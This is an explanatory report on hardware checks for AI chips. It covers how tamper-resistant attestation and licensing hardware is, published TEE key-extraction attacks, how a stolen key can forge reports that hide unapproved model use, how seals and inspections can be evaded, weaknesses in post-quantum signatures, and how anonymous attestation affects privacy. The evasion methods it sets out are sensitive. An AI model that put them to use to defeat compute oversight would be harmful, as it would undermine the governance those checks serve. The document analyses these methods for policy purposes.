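A guarantee processor in a data centre's network card could act sooner by holding back each reply until it had checked a proof. With Sable, a 4,096-token sequence would take about a minute and a half to prove and another 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The card would stop unproved replies from leaving the building, but would not stop the computation that produced them. Because the card would be in the owner's building, the restriction would hold only if the owner could not tamper with it or connect the machines some other way.

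## How well the hardware resists its owner

Guarantee processors, and the chips that sign attestation reports or count down a licence, sit in buildings that belong to the companies they restrict. In August 2024, researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy held a workshop on open questions about such hardware. O'Gara and colleagues, who wrote up the results, concluded that it would need strong protection against tampering, whether or not the attacker opens the device. They thought the attackers might include states.

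### Protection designed for cloud customers

Chip makers developed trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly for cloud computing. A bank that rents part of a server wants to keep out the server's other customers, remote hackers, and the cloud company's own administrators. It worries less that the cloud company will attach laboratory equipment to the server, because the company guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose.

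Hardware meant to restrict its owner must resist an adversary who employs the guards around it, and chip makers don't promise protection in that situation. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on a server's memory from the threats they design for. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### The record of published failures

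Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, has been on sale since 2015 and has failed repeatedly. In 2018 academic researchers published Foreshadow, which extracted an attestation key from an SGX processor using only software on the same machine. SGAxe did so again in 2020. In 2022 ÆPIC Leak exposed protected data, including keys, to anyone with administrator access. Intel responded with updates to the processors' internal code. From 2021 it dropped SGX from new consumer processors but kept it in servers.

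One consumer use of SGX was to stop people from copying Ultra HD Blu-ray films on their own computers. This resembles the AI problem because the film studios were restricting what the machine's owner could do with it.

More recent results concern the server technology that AI companies now use. A group led by KU Leuven published Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and TEE.fail. RMPocalypse came from ETH Zurich and StackWarp from CISPA, a German research centre.

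| Result | What the researchers achieved | Access needed | Equipment cost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Read data that Intel SGX was protecting, and got an altered AMD virtual machine through attestation | Physical access to the server | About $50 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | Extracted an attestation key from an Intel SGX server | Physical access and administrator rights | Under $1,000 | Intel called it out of scope |
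| TEE.fail, 2025 | Extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers, and made unprotected work on an Nvidia GPU look protected | Physical access and administrator rights | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD called it out of scope; Nvidia said physical security at the site reduces the risk |
| RMPocalypse, 2025 | Read protected data and forged attestation on AMD servers | Control of the host software | None | AMD released firmware updates |
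| StackWarp, 2026 | Ran their own code inside a protected AMD virtual machine | Control of the host software | None | AMD released updates |

The owner of a server has all the access that these attacks need. Updates can deal with the two software attacks, as long as verifiers reject reports from machines without the updates. The chip makers offered no comparable fix for the three physical attacks, and stopping them completely would probably take new hardware.

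None of these researchers extracted a key from an Nvidia GPU. TEE.fail attacked the main processor beside the GPU, and the customer relies on that processor's report too. The results also provide little evidence about off-switches and guarantee processors, which nobody has yet built in a form that researchers could attack.

Compromising a whole data centre takes work even with cheap equipment. A company with 16,000 GPUs has 2,000 servers if each holds eight. If extracting the key from each server took a technician a full day, 40 technicians would need 50 working days. A state could easily manage that, and so could a company, though it would have to trust 40 people to keep quiet. Ansari is right that laboratory attacks are hard to repeat on thousands of chips, but that difficulty offers less protection against attacks that don't need a laboratory.

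### What one stolen key allows

A verifier trusts an attestation report because only the chip is supposed to have the key that signed it. Anyone who copies the key can write a report about any software, include the verifier's fresh random number, and sign it on an ordinary laptop. The manufacturer's certificate still passes the check because it authenticates the key, not the key's location. A company could then report that a protected server was running an approved model while it ran Kimi K3 somewhere else. A stolen key would also undermine location checks, since a fast reply would no longer show that the chip was nearby.

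The damage from one stolen key depends on which reports the verifier accepts. A treaty body might keep a register of chips and expect a report from each. A cheating company would then need a key for every chip it wanted to misrepresent, and the treaty body might detect a copied key if it appeared in two places at once. But if a service accepts a report from any genuine chip, a company can use one stolen key to fake reports for any number of servers.

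Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, was especially fragile because all the computers that processed its transactions shared a master key. Each computer received the key after passing attestation and kept it inside SGX. The 2022 paper *SGX.Fail* reported extracting this key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. Intel had already released an update for the flaw used in the attack, but machines without the update could still pass attestation.

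### Sealing the chip

A physical barrier around the chip can make tampering harder. FIPS 140, an American and Canadian standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels of protection. At level 2, a device must show evidence of tampering, for example with a seal. At level 4, it must detect attempts to break in from any direction and respond by erasing its keys.

As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers did break an older IBM device. The lack of a public break is only modest evidence of strength, because the makers publish little about how the protection works, and a state that had defeated it would be unlikely to say so.

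A tamper-evident enclosure is the simplest to build, since it probably doesn't need a battery or a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material. Most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals turned out to be beatable, but beating thousands of them without anyone noticing would be hard.

A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that work all the time, using a battery when the power is off. One design runs a fine conducting mesh through the walls and measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if someone cuts it.

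Erasing the keys is a good response if the device guards a bank's secrets, because a thief wants the keys. The owner of an AI chip wants its computing power, so the enclosure also has to make the chip useless. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that manufacturers could add to existing designs to send a damaging voltage through critical parts. New chips could instead contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently. A more experimental option is a reactive material that burns out components.

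False alarms would be expensive with any of these. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly detected tampering each year, a company with 16,000 individually sealed chips would lose 16 working chips a year, each worth tens of thousands of dollars.

A third approach uses a physically unclonable function to derive a secret key from the device's enclosure. No two enclosures are exactly alike, so the device can measure small irregularities in the walls and calculate the key from them each time it needs it. If someone drills through a wall, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key, which it needs to sign attestation reports and decrypt its data.

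This works without a battery, but calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest adding sensors that react in milliseconds. Losing the key disables a chip only if the chip needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware. An owner who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

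The restriction's design affects how easily an enclosure can protect it. In Ansari's comparison, the embedded off-switch has the advantage of redundancy, but its thousands of security blocks lie exposed across the chip. A guarantee processor inside a single enclosure is easier to protect physically, but an attacker has only one target to defeat. Ansari considers the performance counters on existing GPUs the weakest basis for a restriction, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. The counters might still be good enough for domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

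### Heat, repairs and scale

AI servers are much harder to seal than a small cryptographic device. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so 72 of them in one rack can produce up to about 86 kilowatts. If the wall of the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall goes around both, air or liquid has to pass through it without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the chip. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

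Sealed chips also break down. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory another 72. That is about 9% per GPU per year. If faults are independent, the chance of at least one in an enclosure with *n* GPUs is

1 − 0.91^*n*,

which is 53% a year for eight GPUs and 99.9% for 72. Technicians can clear some faults by restarting the machine, so they would not have to open the enclosure every time.

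Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare GPUs in each enclosure so that it can keep working after a few fail. This is simpler in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But an attacker who opens it gets more GPUs. At the extreme, the enclosure is the whole data centre, and security depends mostly on cameras, guards and inspectors.

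### Whether inspection is enough

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose the owner has opened a share *p* of the enclosures, and an inspector who examines an opened one recognises the tampering with probability *q*. If the inspectors choose *k* enclosures at random, the probability that they find at least one case is about

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*k*.

If a company opened 1,000 of 16,000 individually sealed chips, inspectors who examined 50 of the chips and never missed a broken seal would have a 96% chance of catching it. If they missed half the broken seals they examined, the chance would still be 80%.

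Inspectors who visit monthly could also catch a forbidden training run before it finished. At their peak rate, 1,000 H100s need 58 days to perform 10^25 operations, so at least one visit would fall during the run. This is a good argument for Ansari's view that tamper evidence is enough for treaties that limit large training runs.

Inspection is much weaker against someone who only wants to run Kimi K3 on eight GPUs. Inspectors who check 50 of 16,000 chips have only a 2.5% chance of checking any of those eight.

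Inspection also cannot stop an owner who does not mind being caught, such as a government that has openly left a treaty. Other governments could respond with sanctions or threats, but the chips would keep working unless they had a tamper response that the state's laboratories could not defeat. If a treaty requires only evidence of past training, a tamper response seems hard to justify, because it adds cost and might destroy working chips.

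### Looking for hidden functions

The owner also has reasons to distrust the hardware. A guarantee processor could contain a hidden function that spies on the owner's work or lets a foreign government switch off the chips. It could also have a deliberate flaw that lets insiders escape the restrictions.

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for such functions. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposals recommend open designs for the guarantee processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are both designs for a root of trust. Google launched OpenTitan with several partners, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra for use inside data-centre chips.

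Even if a chip's design is public, the finished chip may not match it. Engineers use software to turn the design into a physical layout, and a factory then makes the chip from that layout. Someone could add a hidden function at either step, so auditors would have to examine the chip physically.

Examining a chip thoroughly usually means removing its layers one at a time and photographing them, which destroys the chip. Auditors can therefore check only a sample. If the factory had altered 10% of the chips, a random sample of 29 would include at least one altered chip with 95% probability, though the auditors would still have to recognise the alteration. They would also have to choose the sample themselves, after manufacture, so that the factory could not prepare clean chips for it.

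Petrie and Aarne also suggest using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA has a repeating structure, so irregularities may be easier to find. Its owner can also arrange the same logic in many ways, which makes it hard for a factory to know where to put a hidden circuit. Comparing the outputs of processors from several manufacturers, as in the flexHEG design for two hostile blocs, could give some protection against a hidden function that auditors missed.

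These methods are less useful for the AI chip itself, because its design is secret. A law could require manufacturers to show their designs to auditors bound by confidentiality, but a rival government might not trust those auditors.

### Cryptography fixed in the silicon

Even a chip that nobody can open may accept a forged signature if someone breaks the mathematics behind the signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the public cannot tell whether the findings affect the signatures in any AI chip. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are meant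 to withstand quantum computers.

If someone found a way to calculate a manufacturer's secret key from the public key in its chips, they could sign any firmware, and every chip with that public key would accept it. The chips' enclosures would not prevent this, because the attacker would not have to open them. If the code that checks the first signature is in read-only memory, the manufacturer could not fully repair the chips with an update.

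Three days before the joint statement, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned of this problem in national security equipment. It said that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some hardware may need replacing. New equipment of this kind must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

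In the version of the embedded off-switch that Ansari describes, each block checks elliptic-curve signatures with a public key in read-only memory. Anyone with a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge these signatures and issue unlimited licences. Petrie's alternative block, which compares secret bits, would not have this weakness.

Post-quantum algorithms may themselves need replacing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that AI had helped significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. In November, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking those standards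 and currently needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks. But the group expects the attack to improve, and recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and designing systems so that people can replace a scheme quickly.

For a chip's firmware, a combined scheme would accept a file *m* only if

Verify₁(*pk*₁, H(*m*), *s*₁) and Verify₂(*pk*₂, H(*m*), *s*₂)

are both true. A forger would have to break both signature schemes, provided that the hash function remained secure. If the chip accepted either signature alone, breaking the weaker scheme would be enough.

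Post-quantum signatures are also larger. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of NIST's ML-DSA standard is 2,420 bytes. In the earlier example of a million chips that need 20 billion licences a day, the signatures would grow from about 1.3 terabytes a day to 48 terabytes. The authority could probably handle that, but each of the 10,000 blocks on every chip would also need a larger circuit to check them.

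The NSA advises buyers to make sure equipment has enough spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. Even then, the old signature scheme usually protects the update that installs its replacement, so the manufacturer has to send that update before anyone can forge one, or include a second scheme from the start. If a chip's only scheme is fixed in read-only memory and fails, the only complete remedy is to replace the chip.

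## What the checks reveal about people and their work

Hardware checks produce information about the people who own and use the machines, even when nobody has broken a rule. They can reveal who owns a chip, where it is, what software is on it, what work it is doing, and when. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference design from the organisation that sets internet standards, warns that attestation reveals a lot about a device's internal state and potentially about its users. A report from a blood pressure monitor, for example, may reveal something about the patient. An authority rarely needs all five kinds of information to enforce a rule, and some designs supply far more than others.

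### One research group under four designs

Suppose four university researchers study police violence. They run Kimi K3 on one server with eight Nvidia B300s to compare witness statements. The law allows this, but a government authority requires some kind of check on every AI server. The researchers have promised the witnesses confidentiality, and they would rather the government did not know when they start on a new case.

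If the authority uses attestation with a fixed chip identity, it receives a signed report each time the server starts. The report identifies the chips, the firmware and the program. If the measurement covers the weights, the report also identifies the model, Kimi K3. The witness statements stay on the server, but the authority can see that the server, which normally starts at nine on weekdays, started at midnight three times in the week after a shooting. If the university's invoice lists the chips' serial numbers, the authority can also find out whose server it is.

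With offline licences, the authority sees only requests for new licences and learns nothing about the software. Each licence is good for a week of work at full speed, so if the group asks for one every two weeks, its chips are busy about half the time. If it starts asking every week, its work has doubled.

With anonymous attestation, the authority learns that some genuine server is running Kimi K3, but not which one. A rule enforced wholly on the device might stop the chips from joining a large cluster but otherwise let them run anything, so the authority would learn nothing from the group's daily work. Petrie and Aarne count this as an advantage of a guarantee processor, since sensitive data need not leave the device.

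| What the authority could learn | Attestation with a fixed chip identity | Offline licence | Anonymous attestation | Rule enforced on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's identity | Yes, once someone connects the chip to its buyer | Yes, if it licenses only known owners | Only that the chip is one of many genuine ones | No |
| Chip's location | Roughly, if it times the replies | Not from the licence | Not from the proof | No |
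| Software installed | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Content of the work | Perhaps which model, but not the data | No | Perhaps which model, but not the data | No |
| Times of use | The time of each check | Roughly how much the chip works | The time of each check, but not whose it was | No |

The table leaves out what the authority can learn from the network. A message sent over the internet carries a network address, which may identify the university regardless of what the cryptography hides. With an offline licence, the group could avoid this by carrying the file on a memory stick.

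### How separate checks become a history

*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes a privacy problem with the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in many personal computers. Each TPM has a permanent key pair. If it used those keys to prove that it was genuine, everyone who checked would see the same public key and could link all the owner's transactions.

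Suppose the research group's server has to attest to the authority, to an archive of court records and to a company that stores its files, and all three keep logs of public keys and times. Each log reveals little by itself, but anyone who combines them can see that one server opened certain court files on Monday, stored a large new file on Tuesday and ran all night on Wednesday. Being able to connect records in this way is called linkability, and it does not require a name. If a single invoice connects the key to the university, the entire history can be tied to the university, including the part from before anyone saw the invoice.

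Removing the key from the reports may not be enough. Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a draft for the IETF, warn that a combination of ordinary details can identify a device as well as a serial number does. Suppose a million servers send reports. One in 10 has the group's firmware version, one in 20 its driver, one in 50 its set of programs and one in 100 its settings. If these details are independent, the number of servers that match all four is about

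1,000,000 / (10 × 20 × 50 × 100) = 1.

Hashes of customisable software are especially revealing. If researchers compile their own version of a program, its hash may appear in no other report.

Giving every chip the same key would make the keys useless for tracking. But as Camenisch points out, once someone extracted that key from one chip and published it, no verifier could tell a real chip from a fake one.

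### A certifying intermediary

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, first put an intermediary between the chip and the verifier.

1. The intermediary has a list of the permanent public keys of all genuine chips.
2. When the research group's server has to attest, its chip creates a temporary key pair. It sends the temporary public key to the intermediary and authenticates it with the permanent key.
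3. The intermediary looks up the permanent key. If the key is on the list, the intermediary signs a certificate for the temporary key.
4. The chip shows the verifier the certificate and signs its report with the temporary key.

Using a new temporary key each time stops the archive and the storage company from matching their logs by key. To deal with stolen keys, the intermediary can remove published ones from its list and refuse those that request suspiciously many certificates.

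However, the intermediary knows which permanent key is behind each temporary one. If it shares its records with a verifier, or someone steals them, the verifier can identify the chip. The intermediary also has to be online for every new certificate while staying as secure as an authority that normally works offline. Camenisch's *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* considers the need for trust the more severe drawback, because it was unclear who would provide such a service. For AI chips, the obvious candidates are the manufacturer and the government, and the research group may not want either to hold these records.

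### Direct anonymous attestation

*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) introduces a scheme that keeps the intermediary out of each check. The Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM.

1. The chip picks a secret number *f*.
2. It identifies itself to an issuer with its permanent key, and sends *f* in a disguised form. The issuer signs *f* without seeing it. This normally has to happen only once.
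3. When a verifier asks for attestation, the chip gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has the issuer's signature on a secret number. The verifier sees neither the number nor the signature. The proof vouches for a temporary key, which signs the report.
4. The chip also sends a pseudonym, *N* = *b*^*f* mod *p*, and proves that it used the same *f*. Here *p* is a large prime number, *b* is a number called the base, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*.

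This example uses small numbers to show how a chip can prove that it holds *f* without sending it. Let *p* = 23, *b* = 2 and *f* = 6. The pseudonym is the remainder when 2^6, or 64, is divided by 23, which is 18.

1. The chip picks a random number *r*, say 9, and sends 2^9 mod 23, which is 6.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge *c*, say 3.
3. The chip computes *s* = *r* − *cf* = 9 − 18 = −9. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when *p* is 23, so it adds 11 and sends *s* = 2.
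4. The verifier checks that 2^*s* × 18^*c* mod 23 equals the number it received at the start. It does, because 4 × 5,832 leaves a remainder of 6.

The verifier never sees *r*, so it cannot calculate *f* from *s*. A cheat who doesn't know *f* can prepare for only one guess at the challenge, because anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same first number could calculate *f* from the two answers. With numbers this small, the verifier could try every possible *f*, but in the example settings Camenisch gives, *p* has nearly 500 digits. The full scheme uses the same method to prove possession of the issuer's signature.

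Even if the issuer gives the verifier all its records, they don't help identify the chip that attested. Brickell and colleagues say the anonymity cannot be revoked, unlike in some similar schemes where an authority can identify a signer.

The protection could fail later, because it depends on nobody being able to calculate *f* from a pseudonym. A large enough quantum computer could do that, and someone who had kept old reports could then link those from the same chip. The issuer also receives a pseudonym when a chip enrols with its permanent key, so the issuer's records would then show which chip had sent the reports.

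Corrupt software on the computer around the chip can also undo the anonymity. Camenisch notes that it can add an identifier to every message, although removing the software restores the privacy. In 2008 Smyth, Ryan and Chen showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* how corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy by exploiting a weakness in the version for TPMs. Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues later found in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* that existing methods of analysing such schemes could pass insecure ones as secure. These problems are reasons to expect mistakes in any new version for AI chips, but they don't undermine the basic idea.

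### Anonymity and stolen keys

If a verifier can't tell genuine chips apart, it also can't tell when a report was made with a key copied from one of them. A company with 2,000 servers could then use one stolen key to fake all their reports. The verifier has to detect the copied key without learning who everyone else is.

In direct anonymous attestation, the verifier can use the pseudonym to catch a stolen key in two ways. If someone has published a stolen *f*, the verifier can calculate its pseudonym and compare that with the one it received. In the small example, a stolen *f* of 4 would give 2^4 = 16, which does not match 18. If the thief has kept *f* private, the verifier can still notice one pseudonym appearing too often, but only if the base *b* stays the same from check to check. Honest chips then also send the same pseudonym every time.

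| How the parties choose the base | What the verifier can link | When it can catch a stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| The chip picks a new one at random each time | Nothing | Only after someone publishes the key |
| From the verifier's name and the date | One chip's checks on the same day | Also if the key appears too often in a day |
| From the verifier's name alone | All of one chip's checks with that verifier | Also if the key appears too often over any period |

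Under the daily scheme, the company's 2,000 faked reports would all have the same pseudonym. If the authority accepted at most ten reports a day from each pseudonym, the company would need 200 stolen keys to get them all accepted in one day. The research group's server would have a new pseudonym each day, so the authority could count its checks within a day but not follow it through the week. The archive's name gives a different base, so the pseudonyms in its log would not match those in the authority's.

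In *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Chen says users can decide whether a particular verifier may link their signatures. In practice, a verifier can refuse service to anyone who prevents linking by picking a random base. Camenisch argued that deriving the base only from the verifier's name drastically reduces privacy, making the scheme worse in this respect than the intermediary it replaced.

In Camenisch's remedy, the group's server shows its pseudonym in the morning and collects ten one-time certificates, the day's limit. It later presents one with each report, using a random base. One way to issue certificates that the authority can't later recognise is a blind signature, in which the server multiplies the certificate by a secret factor, the authority signs the product, and the server removes the factor. Each certificate works with only one verifier and only for the chip that collected it.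 The authority can therefore limit how often a stolen key works without linking the group's reports, and the TPM needs no changes.

Ounsworth and colleagues describe a newer system of this type, Privacy Pass, in which a user's device attests to one party and then gives websites tokens that the websites cannot trace back to the device. They warn that timing, network addresses and small groups of users can weaken this protection. If only one server collects certificates at two in the morning and someone uses a certificate a minute later, the authority can guess that it came from that server.

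Anonymity also limits what the authority can enforce. It can require a server to run approved software, but it cannot find a particular smuggled chip or refuse a licence to a particular owner. For export controls, the government wants to know who owns a chip and where it is.

### Claims that reveal little

A report can reveal too much even if it doesn't name anyone. Ounsworth and colleagues recommend that a service receive a result such as "baseline satisfied" instead of a list of every program and version. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a server's firmware is on an approved list without showing which entry it is. This would hide the research group among everyone else with approved software. The proof would not help if the researchers had compiled their own program, because that program would not be on the list. Someone also has to examine the details before issuing the result, so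 the privacy risk moves to that examiner.

A guarantee processor could run the checks on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes signed "receipts" for each piece of work. The processors add up the FLOP in a model's receipts but show outsiders only a claim about the total, such as that it is less than 10^21 FLOP. The Institute for Progress compares hardware verification to a car's odometer, which let sellers prove how much a car had been driven.

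An odometer does not show where the car went, but a garage that records the reading at every visit learns how much its owner drives. Claims about FLOP leak in the same way. Suppose a company has proved that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator may ask about other limits. It asks whether the figure is below 5 × 10^24, then picks the middle of whichever half remains. After *k* answers, the uncertainty is

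10^25 / 2^*k*.

Ten answers narrow the figure to a range of about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the original range. Fixing the limit in advance would prevent this.

Checks against a fixed limit can still reveal information when the result changes. If the research group proves every week that it used less than 10^21 FLOP and then sends no proof one week, the authority learns that the group was probably busier that week. The IETF document similarly notes that an attacker who knows which values a service accepts may be able to infer a device's values from how the service responds.

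Proving that something did not happen takes much more information. To show that its chips took no part in a forbidden training run, a company needs receipts for all the work they did instead, adding up to their full capacity, with proof of any idle time. The devices have to keep this complete record even if the final claim is only one sentence. If the devices cannot check a rule automatically, an inspector may have to read the detailed receipts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests having the inspector read them in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember, and perhaps later using an AI inspector that passes on only its conclusion.

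When an AI model is tested, the developer wants to hide the model and the evaluator wants to hide the questions. A flexHEG device could run the test and reveal only the result to each side, and a prototype already exists on current confidential computing hardware. A developer who could submit many slightly different models might learn what scores well, so the evaluator would need to limit the number of attempts.

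A device can also reveal only roughly where it is. It could time a landmark's reply without identifying itself, then sign only a statement that it is in an allowed area, though whoever runs the landmark could refuse to answer devices that don't identify themselves. If the landmark does the timing, the device can delay its reply to hide how close it is. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore, could wait until its reply showed only that it was within 1,800 kilometres.

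### Why flexHEG gave up on untracked chips

The original flexHEG design was meant to offer more privacy than any of these schemes. Because Dalrymple's devices would have enforced the rules by themselves, no authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rules would also have limited how they could be changed, so that a later update could not, for instance, make the chips start reporting to a government.

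*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* relaxes both this aim and the goal of full automation. When a device cannot check a rule, its owner has to share at least some information with an authority, and occasional inspections require a registry of owners and locations.

Aarne and Petrie list what it would take to do without the registry. Every device would have to be perfectly tamper-proof and disable itself beyond repair if someone opened it. The devices would have to block every violation, so that governments never needed to find and punish anyone. And nobody could be worried about chips that lack the devices. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first rely on flexHEG.

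Restricting future rules is also hard, because engineers would have to define "reporting to an authority" or "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to recognise either in any future update. Engineers could never change that firmware, so they would have to get it right from the start. Even if they could, governments might not agree to limit their own powers.

Under the revised plan, a registry might list the research group's server with the university's name and address. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are switched on and off, and that owners explain to inspectors any time the devices were off, since someone could have tampered with the chip then. If the researchers switched off their server for an August holiday, they might have to tell inspectors that they were away. Cameras could replace some inspectors' visits, provided the pictures showed nothing about the computation.

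The plan still keeps some of the original privacy. Aarne and Petrie call it "deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance", because owners would know what they were proving and could refuse, unlike with a device that secretly sends out data. But refusing would itself reveal something, and under most such agreements an owner who refused could expect a penalty. The research group may be better protected by the suggestion that owners who prove their chips are in small clusters, with slow connections to the outside, might not have to prove anything more about their work.

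### Whose privacy the hardware protects

The hardware that reports on the research group's server can also protect people who use a server run by someone else. In the private AI services that Apple and others run, a user's phone checks the server before sending a request, and the operator should not be able to read the request. The operator reveals some information about its software so that users can keep their messages private.

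| Who | What the hardware can hide | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who uses a private AI service | The witness's messages, from the company that runs the service | Little from the attestation, because it describes the server |
| The company that runs the service | Its model's weights, from customers and the data centre's staff | What software it runs, to anyone who checks |
| The researchers, on a rented server | The witness statements, from the cloud company | Their software, to anyone they ask to check it |
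| The researchers, on their own server under government checks | Details of the work, if the claims are minimal | Their software, location or times of use, depending on the design |

IFP argues that hardware verification could remove the need to choose between leaving AI unchecked and accepting intrusive oversight. This is convincing for the content of people's work, since a proof about a model need not include anyone's messages. It is less convincing for ownership and location, which a registry records even if each claim about the work discloses as little as possible. A witness can keep more information from the company that runs an AI service, but that does not compensate the researchers, who lose some privacy to the authority that checks their server.

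The loss of privacy is also greatest for small owners. A report from a server that handles requests from 100,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, even with a fixed chip identity. But if four researchers own a server, a report that it started at midnight is close to a record of what those four people did. Moving to a rented server would hide their activity among that of other customers, but they would then need the cloud company's permission to run their model. An exemption for small clusters would let them keep both their own server and their privacy, but it would also let anyone else run Kimi K3 on eight GPUs without a check.

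## Who decides what may run, and the fear of surveillance

If a government enforced its rules entirely on the device, the four researchers' server would not report anything about their work, but the government would still control what they could run, because the server would block any job that the rules forbade.

Privacy techniques such as anonymous attestation reduce what a chip reveals, but they don't change who holds the key that signs the chip's rules. Two earlier disputes concerned that kind of power, one over an encryption chip for telephones in the 1990s and the other over personal computers in the 2000s.

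### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let the police unscramble them. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) explains that each device would have its own key, split into two parts stored in separate databases. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could request both parts and decode the calls.

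A key can be split so that one part is useless by itself. Suppose the key is 1101. Someone picks a random first part, say 0110, and writes a second part with a 1 wherever the key and the first part differ, which gives 1011. Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1101. A person with only the first part learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key, some second part would produce it.

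The administration promised that two independent bodies, which it had not yet chosen, would run the databases. But the Attorney General, who heads the department that prosecutes federal crimes, would set up both. The mathematics protected callers from a single dishonest official but did not protect them from a government that controlled both bodies.

The programme was voluntary, and the White House said it gave the police no new authority. The White House left open whether the government would restrict other strong encryption by law, calling this a fundamental question for a later review.

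The privacy group EPIC (1995) later obtained FBI files on the subject. The files showed that in February 1993, two months before the announcement, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had concluded that such technical solutions would work only if every encryption product included them, and that this would require legislation. In May 1994, Assistant Attorney General Jo Ann Harris nevertheless told a Senate subcommittee that the administration had "absolutely no intention" of making anyone use a particular kind of cryptography.

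The files don't prove that Harris misled the Senate, since an administration can reject its agencies' advice, but they show why a voluntary restriction creates pressure for a compulsory one. A drug dealer could buy a different phone, so Clipper would catch few careful criminals while other encryption was on sale. Congress never passed a compulsory restriction, and Clipper had been abandoned by 1996. AI chips that need a licence would create the same pressure as long as people could buy chips without that requirement.

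### Trusted computing

The dispute over personal computers began with the trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip that can attest to a computer's software. Microsoft was also planning Palladium, a set of Windows features that would use new hardware to isolate programs and prove their identity to other computers.

In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, the security researcher Ross Anderson (2003) argued that these projects would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He expected censorship to grow gradually. First, a court would order computers to delete an image of child abuse. Then someone would win a similar order in a libel or copyright case, and eventually a dictator's police would erase everything a dissident had written.

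Anderson also expected large companies to gain at the expense of small ones. For example, a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each client before it could move them to a rival word processor. Free software would need an expensive evaluation to be approved for use with protected files, and any modified version would lose that approval. Similarly, if chips accepted only certified weights, a hospital that fine-tuned an approved AI model would lose the model's approval.

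Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the digital rights group EFF, made a narrower case. Schoen accepted that the hardware had real security benefits and that nothing in the designs stopped anyone from running a program, but objected to attestation. In 2003, a bank that required Microsoft's browser could not tell when a customer's browser was impersonating it. Attestation would let the bank detect the impersonation and turn the customer away. The designers replied that owners could always decline to attest, but Schoen thought this choice meant little if declining cut people off from services they needed.

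Schoen's remedy was "Owner Override", which would let an owner physically at the computer make it issue an attestation describing whatever software the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so the bank would still learn about changes that the owner had not made. But the override would prevent game companies from detecting cheats, and nobody could safely send secret data to a computer whose owner they distrusted. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies had so far resisted the idea. Stanford CIS (2003), an internet law centre, compared the override with a legal ban on misusing attestation. It reached no firm view, but suggested that lawyers might prefer the ban and technologists the override.

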